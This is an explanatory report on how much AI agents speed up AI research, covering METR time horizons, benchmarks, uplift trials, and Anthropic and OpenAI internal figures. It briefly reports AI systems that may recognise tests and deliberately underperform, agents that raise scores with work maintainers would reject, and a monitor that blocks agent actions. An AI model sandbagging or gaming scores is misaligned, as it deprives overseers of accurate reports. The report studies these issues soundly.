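### Why 50% and 80% success give very different lengths

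Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In the equation, the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/k), so these figures imply a k of about 0.58, which makes the curve rather flat. Halving the length of a task raises the chance of success only from 50% to 60%, and the task has to be almost eleven times shorter to reach 80%. If k were 1, it would have to be only four times shorter.

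The curve is flat because a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a long time horizon can therefore still consistently fail at some much shorter tasks.

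Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% success would give a horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The seven-second figure is an extrapolation, but it illustrates how much longer a 50% horizon is than the work someone could delegate without checking.

Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. If a program can check the result in seconds, the developer can run the agent again after a failure. An agent that has to complete ten steps in a row without any checks will finish correctly about 11% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and about 0.1% of the time if each has a 50% chance. The choice matters much less for measuring the speed of progress, because METR finds very similar trends at both rates.

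### Where the measure stands and where it runs out

METR's estimates rose quickly between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026:

| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
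| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from a new set of tasks that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used to update the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon of frontier models now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months and a little over threefold if every seven.

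METR needed new tasks because it can estimate an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails at something. The longest tasks in the older set took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable, so the "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, is little help in judging how much longer a task it could complete.

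Longer tasks raise this limit, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. When METR (2026) expanded the older set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Most human times in the newest set are also estimates.

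The effect of these errors depends on whether they are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If every estimate of human time is double the true value, the true horizons are half as long as METR reports, but they double just as quickly. If METR overestimates only the longest tasks, it overstates both the newest models' abilities and the recent pace of improvement. Nearly all the guesswork concerns long tasks, so the 3.6-month doubling time rests on weaker data than METR's seven-month figure for 2019 to 2025.

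The people METR hires have also never seen the project before. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long someone who knows the work would need. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a 40-hour horizon might correspond to four hours of a specialist's work.

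In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the sample of people small and biased. He also cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real jobs: software can score every task, the agent never has to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt.

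These are good reasons not to read a time horizon as the length of a job an agent can take over. They matter less for comparisons between models, since all the models are tested on the same flawed tasks. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons there differ greatly in length.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic has repeatedly run a test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

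A training run that took 52 minutes with the original code would take one minute with the model's version. This doesn't show that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times as fast, because the test starts from code with much room for improvement, whereas a developer that spends billions on chips has good reason to have removed most of the waste already. The test is better evidence of the agent's skill than of how much a real laboratory could still speed up its training.

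Agents have gone from low to nearly perfect scores on two public benchmarks with fixed goals. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a real bug report and the code of an open-source project, and its fix counts as successful if it passes the project's tests. Scores rose from a few percent to nearly the maximum in two years.

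Reproducing a paper is useful practice for research, but the agent is given a result that someone has already obtained. A researcher who tries a new idea does not know whether it will work, and has to judge if a failure comes from a bad idea or a bug in the code.

### Research with more freedom

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in the project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. This question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

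Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, the strong model would be right about 65% of the time with the researchers' method and just over 79% with the agents' method.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, while two people working 40-hour weeks put in about 80. The agents also shared their findings with one another as they worked. The computing power for the whole project cost only about $18,000, or about $22 for each hour of an agent's work. A company with enough suitable questions could afford to run many such projects at once.

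Finding such questions may be the hard part. The researchers had turned an open problem into a score, and the agents could then look for ways to raise it. The weak transfer to full-scale models suggests that some of what they found was specific to the test. Anthropic is right that agents can run a research project from hypothesis to result, but the 97% measures success on a small-scale version of the problem people wanted to solve.

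A second Anthropic study compared Claude models' choices of what to do next in research with those of human researchers. It used 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers and Claude were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. Several Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, given how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

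Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%, a difference of about 17 moments. Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures do not show that the models have better judgement than the researchers.

Suppose a researcher chooses well at 90 out of 100 decision points and a model at 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. At the 10 points where the researcher chose badly, the model will choose well about 6 times. If the two are compared only at those 10 points, the model wins about 60% of the time, even though it makes four times as many mistakes overall.

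The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments. But the judge was a Claude model, and it compared proposals without evidence of how the model's advice would have turned out. The researchers had also been working with the Claude models of early 2026, so the detours may include many that those models had failed to prevent, which would put those models at a disadvantage against a newer one.

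Kinniment and colleagues tested broader judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, a task that is part of METR's real work and can't be checked automatically. METR's own researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

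Models made some progress at designing evaluations. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar", while Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few tasks of this type, so it is hard to say how quickly models are improving at them, and one more good proposal could change the assessment.

The results are consistent if choosing the next step in an investigation that somebody else has defined takes less judgement than deciding which evaluation would give researchers information they need. Models are getting better at the first task, but even the best rarely meet a professional standard on the second.

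### Code and reports that people have to accept

Automated tests are better at checking whether a program works than whether it is well written. In March 2026, METR published a study of code changes that AI systems had written for SWE-bench. The open-source projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. At that rate, an agent that passes 80% of the tests has a success rate closer to 40% by the maintainers' standard.

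A rejected change can still be useful, because a second attempt may fix the problem. Maintainers often send back work by human contributors too. But somebody has to read the change and explain what is wrong with it, and the benchmark does not measure that time. For a company that wants to produce research faster, the relevant measure is how much usable work it gets per hour of its staff's attention.

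Epoch AI ran a broader test, reported in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which six models tried tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's combined measure of many benchmarks.

The trial held agents to the standard expected of an employee, which is demanding for a tool. A draft that needs an hour of corrections fails, even if it saves time for someone who would otherwise have spent a day writing it. The trial is therefore strong evidence that current agents cannot replace Epoch's researchers, but much weaker evidence about whether they make those researchers faster. Measuring a speedup requires a different kind of experiment.

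### People working with AI

In 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. IBM's article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the design. Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, from fixing bugs to adding features, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

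The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to speed up their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

One participant, Quentin Anthony, suggested that people treat a language model as a button that might solve the whole problem, and keep pressing it because that is more fun. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, said METR did not yet know why the developers' impressions were so wrong. He also stressed that the time a task takes is only one part of productivity.

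The slowdown result is now out of date. It applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their own code very well, so they had the least to gain from an assistant without that knowledge. The error in their impressions is still relevant, because staff polls at AI companies also ask people to compare their work with what they would have done without AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with newer tools. The newer models did speed developers up, but the method could no longer show by how much, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it.

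Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer keeps those five out of the study, the experiment will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time each task took no longer measured how much they got done. Three 90-minute tasks done one after the other take four and a half hours. If a developer instead gives all three to agents and finishes them together in two hours, each task appears to take a third longer, even though the developer does the same work in less than half the time.

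A newer design avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants use AI to make the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run as fast as possible. Only the AI model each person uses is randomized. Nobody has to give up AI, so people have less reason to refuse to take part, and they cannot choose which tasks to include.

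In the pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out less than ten months apart.

This comparison is close to the one that matters when companies compete to build more capable AI. If one company's researchers had Fable 5 and a rival's had only a model as good as Opus 4.6, the first company would do this kind of work almost twice as fast. The advantage would disappear if the rival could rent Fable 5.

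But the pilot used only one task, and it was scored by time, as in Anthropic's training-code test. Agents do best on this sort of work. The design also cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR presents the pilot as a trial of the method. Measuring how much a better model helps with research in general would take many more tasks, including some without a clear score.

### Why quick checks make such a difference

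Agents do best on tasks where a computer can quickly check whether they succeeded, partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and in programming and mathematics, software can score millions of attempts. A choice of research direction can be scored only months later, if at all, and by then it may be hard to tell whether a failure was due to the direction or the execution.

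Epoch AI's findings fit this explanation. Progress sped up on three measures of capability, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not clearly speed up on a machine-learning benchmark whose set-up had received less attention in recent training, although the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

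Quick checks also help while the agent is working. If an agent has an even chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, five attempts will produce at least one correct solution 97% of the time. A program that identifies the correct solution therefore makes an unreliable agent almost dependable. Without such a program, a person has to read all five solutions, and if nobody can tell which is right, the extra attempts are useless.

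Attempts are not fully independent. GPT-5 always failed at a third of the tasks, and no number of repetitions would have helped with those. Feedback also lets an agent learn from a failed attempt, and this may matter more than luck. An agent can time a hundred versions of a training script in an afternoon, but a team gets only twelve results a year if it takes a month of experiments to find out whether a research direction is promising.

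People can narrow this difference by turning open questions into measurable ones, as Anthropic's researchers did with their problem about weak supervisors. Agents can then do most of the remaining work, but the result depends on how well the measure captures the original aim. The score can be easier to improve than the thing people care about. For example, agents can pass a project's tests with code that its maintainers would refuse, or close 97% of a gap with methods that transfer poorly to larger models.

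It is less certain that models will continue to lack judgement. Developers could train them on human ratings of research proposals, or on records of which past projects succeeded. The small improvement on METR's evaluation-design task is some evidence that models can learn judgement, at least to a degree. The tests support the narrower claim that models have so far improved much faster at work that can be checked quickly and reliably.

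### From a task to a laboratory's pace

How much a test result implies for the speed of a whole laboratory depends on how much of the laboratory's work resembles the test, which the tests don't measure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the kind of optimisation in METR's pilot takes up 30% of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, doing it 1.8 times as fast would speed up their work overall by about 15%. Even if agents did it instantly, the gain would be only about 43%.

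The tests also don't reproduce the wait for chips that slows research at a frontier developer. The agents in Anthropic's supervision study could run their experiments for $18,000, and running a script that trains a small model requires little hardware.

Tests can also make agents look less useful than they are. METR publishes time horizons only for models that the public can use, while developers may already be working with stronger ones. Companies can reorganise their work around agents, for instance by having one person direct many of them, and a test of one agent on one task cannot measure the benefit. METR also points out that AI systems can typically tell when someone is testing them, and that a capable one might deliberately underperform. Its researchers have been improving the software that looks for this and for cheating.

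Internal company records cover real work but lack experimental controls. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below what one might expect from METR's horizon of a working week. The pace of a whole company can still rise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

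## Measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much their own agents contribute to AI research. The figures cover the everyday work of a frontier developer, including parts that no test imitates. But there is no control group, and the companies decide what to count. For Anthropic alone, the results for 2026 range from a doubling to a 45-fold increase:

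| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | July to September 2026 | over 45 times |
| Staff's estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | about 4 times |
| Staff's estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | October 2026 | about 12 times |
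| Share of research and development work that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% |
| Pace of improvement in benchmark scores, compared with earlier years | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times |

### Code written by Claude

In February 2025, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. Until then, Claude had written only a few percent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of merged code to Claude. The company's leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

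The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic put the figure for the third quarter at over 45 times.

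Claude's true share of the code is probably well above 80%. If engineers wrote the remaining fifth themselves, each would be writing 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024, even though engineers now mostly direct and review. Part of the explanation, according to Anthropic, is that its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work and that the remaining fifth includes lines generated by other software.

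Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A line count goes up when an agent writes longer code for the same job, and when it does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so they were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

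Poor quality explains less of the increase than one might expect. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Code volume is also weak evidence of who is ahead, because it has risen almost everywhere and Anthropic's rivals can use agents to write more code too. GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion saved changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of 14 billion a year.

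### Estimates by staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on without AI, so the estimates probably exclude extras such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

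By October, the estimates had tripled. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

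METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of surveys in May 2026. Anthropic's risk report that February had relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used its models, and METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, how its questions were framed and divided up, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automation was complete. Weak survey evidence can therefore lead people to miss an acceleration, as Anthropic risked doing in February, or to exaggerate one, as readers risked doing in October.

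Even accurate estimates of speed would overstate the benefit. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Someone who can make a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour is six times as fast, but they will probably make more charts, and the additional ones are worth less than the first.

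In the same survey, participants estimated a 1.3-fold gain in the value of their work for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. They gave the 2025 estimate from memory, so it is less reliable than one collected at the time would have been.

### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. It collected internal documents and Slack messages and had its own models rate how much of the work AI had done, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint reports that the share of work that Claude leads (level 4) rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above and none at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3, where Claude still needs close direction.

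According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to let AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A model might rate another model's work too generously. Written records may also favour agents, because agents leave a record of everything they do, while a researcher may spend a morning deciding what to try next without writing anything down.

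The steep rise since February partly reflects where the boundaries between the scale's levels fall. If an agent improves from doing two thirds of a task under close direction to doing most of it from a single request, the task moves from level 3 to level 4, even if the researcher saves only a little more time.

Converting the index into a speedup requires further assumptions. Suppose the shares describe how researchers used to divide their working time, with 10% of the work below level 3, 64% at level 3 and 26% at level 4. If level 4 work now takes a tenth as long and level 3 work takes half as long, all the work together takes about 45% as long, so the staff are 2.2 times as fast. If Claude saves only a sixth of the time on level 3 work, they are 1.5 times as fast. The speedup depends mostly on the work that Claude does not lead.

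Anthropic reported that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month.

Anthropic also estimated that, in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The estimates still matter to the argument that a leader could use its agents to catch up on safety because, by these estimates, about 88% of the computing power for AI-driven research went to other work.

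### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028.

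The milestone describes the kind of task an agent can do, but not how often it succeeds. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* ("OpenAI says its AI agents already do 3.1 times more work") reports that over six months, more than half of the successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

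In November, OpenAI updated its estimates of how often agents succeed on their own. The success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. An agent that finishes a third of its tasks unaided can save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot, but a researcher cannot rely on it to complete a day's work.

Success also varies widely by type of task. Agents completed 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the software that runs finished models. A training run needs all of these skills at some point, so the weakest can delay the rest.

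### Agent time, spending and experiments at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents' total was still below the staff's, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure measures how long agents run, regardless of what they produce. It therefore does not show that OpenAI's research has become three or four times as fast. A researcher who starts four agents in the morning and discards three of the results in the evening has still added four agent-workdays. If a newer model finishes the same tasks in half the time, the figure falls even though the agents have become more useful.

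Spending rose even faster. In mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents consumed over $600 worth of tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile consumed over $7,000. By October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so they overstate its own costs if it sells tokens at a profit. At these prices, the October median would come to $600,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days.

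OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments, so giving researchers this much computing power suggests it considers the agents valuable. But the median rose about fourfold in two months, while the success rate on tasks of two to four hours took seven months to double. Much of the increase probably came from running more agents at once and using them for less important work.

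The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This number measures research more directly than lines of code or hours of running time. However, OpenAI notes that computing power became more plentiful while its researchers were adopting Codex, its coding agent, so the total doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

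The November update avoids some of these problems with a survey of what researchers would give up for coding agents. The median respondent would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. By that answer, 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents.

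That is far below the 4-fold and 12-fold gains that Anthropic's staff reported. The two companies may differ, but the difference in their questions probably explains more of the gap. OpenAI asked about the team instead of the individual, and people are likely to answer more carefully when they have to imagine losing colleagues. The answers are still guesses about a trade that nobody has to make, and a team that lost 40% of its members would also lose knowledge that no agent has.

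### From more code to better models

If an engineer merges eight times as much code, the company's models may improve less than eight times as fast, because some of the gain can be lost at each of the several steps between merging code and improving a model.

The first conversion is from code to a researcher's output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate how much more a researcher produces with eight times as much code. In all of them, the researcher's total effective output more than doubles. In a simple model of this kind, researchers divide their time between coding and other work as before, and their output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of their time. Eight times as much code then means 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much output if coding takes half their time, and twice as much if it takes a third.

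Under the stricter assumptions of Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant would at most double their output, and most of an eightfold increase in code would be surplus.

Kwa's conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. The third-quarter figure makes that assumption hard to believe, because in the simple model 45 times as much code would mean 6.7 times as much output if coding takes half of researchers' time. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Only Claude had checked the mathematics.

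More output then has to produce more discoveries. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong described a team that can now test product ideas much more cheaply but finds good ones about as often as before. This can happen if people were already trying their best ideas. Suppose a team used to test 10 ideas a month, of which one in 20 worked, and agents let it test 40. If the additional ideas are just as good, it finds four times as many that work. If only one in 60 of the additional ideas works, it finds twice as many. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes a more hopeful account from an Anthropic researcher, who said that some very promising directions had turned up only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

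Discoveries also require experiments, which need chips. Ho and Whitfill put labour at about a third of research spending. In the intermediate case, where labour and computing power can partly replace each other (σ = 1), a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. An eightfold gain doubles it, and a 12-fold gain multiplies it by about 2.3.

Finally, some of the improvement in models comes from larger training runs, which agents do not directly speed up. If larger runs account for half of past progress and continue to grow at the old pace, multiplying research effort by 1.6 makes models improve only 1.3 times as fast. On these assumptions, even the 12-fold gain makes overall progress only 1.6 times as fast.

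Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied a similarly steep discount. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's staff were reporting severalfold gains, but the company's August risk report put the acceleration of progress at less than a factor of two. OpenAI also expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its figures on code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

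These conversions show why a large gain for individuals can mean a small gain for the company, but the share of labour, the value of σ and the role of larger training runs are too uncertain to calculate how large the company's gain was. One alternative is to skip the intermediate steps and measure how quickly the models improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, headcounts, code statistics and staff surveys. They also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

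The part of the analysis that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

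Three of the models in the analysis, which had finished training between July and October 2026, were unreleased and more capable than any public model. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Outsiders who could test only public models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

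METR combined the scores with evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, adds that the project's staff still disagreed considerably. Most accepted the twofold estimate even though they thought such an acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the importance of computing power.

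### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace after October 2025 could have had causes other than agents. The simplest explanation would be faster growth in training compute, but METR is confident that this did not happen. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Agents fit the timing better, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

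METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast, and AI multiplies that rate by 1.7. Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

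The estimate is higher than the conversions from labour to progress would suggest. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and larger training runs for half of past progress, research effort would have to triple for overall progress to double. To achieve that, labour would have to become 27 times as productive, more than twice what even the October polls reported. Either these assumptions are too pessimistic, or causes other than AI contributed more than METR thinks. Labour might matter more than its share of spending implies, for example because agents find ways to learn more from each experiment.

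METR also looked for shortages that could stop the acceleration within a year. It found no significant limit on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments. Many of the growth models predict that a fixed supply of chips would hold research back, but this finding doesn't test that prediction, because developers keep buying chips. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the project and has little confidence in the final version.

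### Doubts about the twofold estimate

Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If 80% of this smaller acceleration also came from AI, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's original range.

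Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. It had also repeated the published analysis using different statistical methods, different benchmarks and fewer models, and nearly every version gave a similar result. But changing the statistics does not fully answer Ord, because his objection concerns why the scores rose.

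METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make a normal pace afterward look like an acceleration. The index also concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and messier work may have sped up less.

The index can also miss progress. METR points out that AI's mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, their scores have little room to rise, even if the models go on to do far harder things.

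Greenblatt was persuaded and said he had been seriously wrong to expect so little acceleration in 2026. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was also convinced. Their agreement is some evidence for the finding because both had expected the opposite, but neither could examine the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI has probably sped up model development at Anthropic, and the best available estimate of the total speedup is a doubling. The evidence for that figure is much weaker than the evidence that development has sped up at all. Even on Ord's reading, Anthropic is improving its models considerably faster than before.

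### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger precautions once AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached this point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed the public report and a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez adds that METR obtained a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The published estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the company's judgement decided whether the commitment applied.

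Anthropic later changed its assessment. According to Rodriguez, the company says in the latest filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications.

Anthropic has reasons to overstate some figures and understate others. It sells coding agents and was preparing to sell shares, so it benefits if investors and customers believe that Claude makes people far more productive. But a high figure for the acceleration of research triggers costly precautions and makes regulation more likely. The published figures fit both incentives, since they were highest for code and lowest for the quantity that would have triggered the threshold. They also fit the innocent explanation that a large increase in code brings a much smaller increase in progress.

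Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say by how much. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### What the companies do not disclose

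METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

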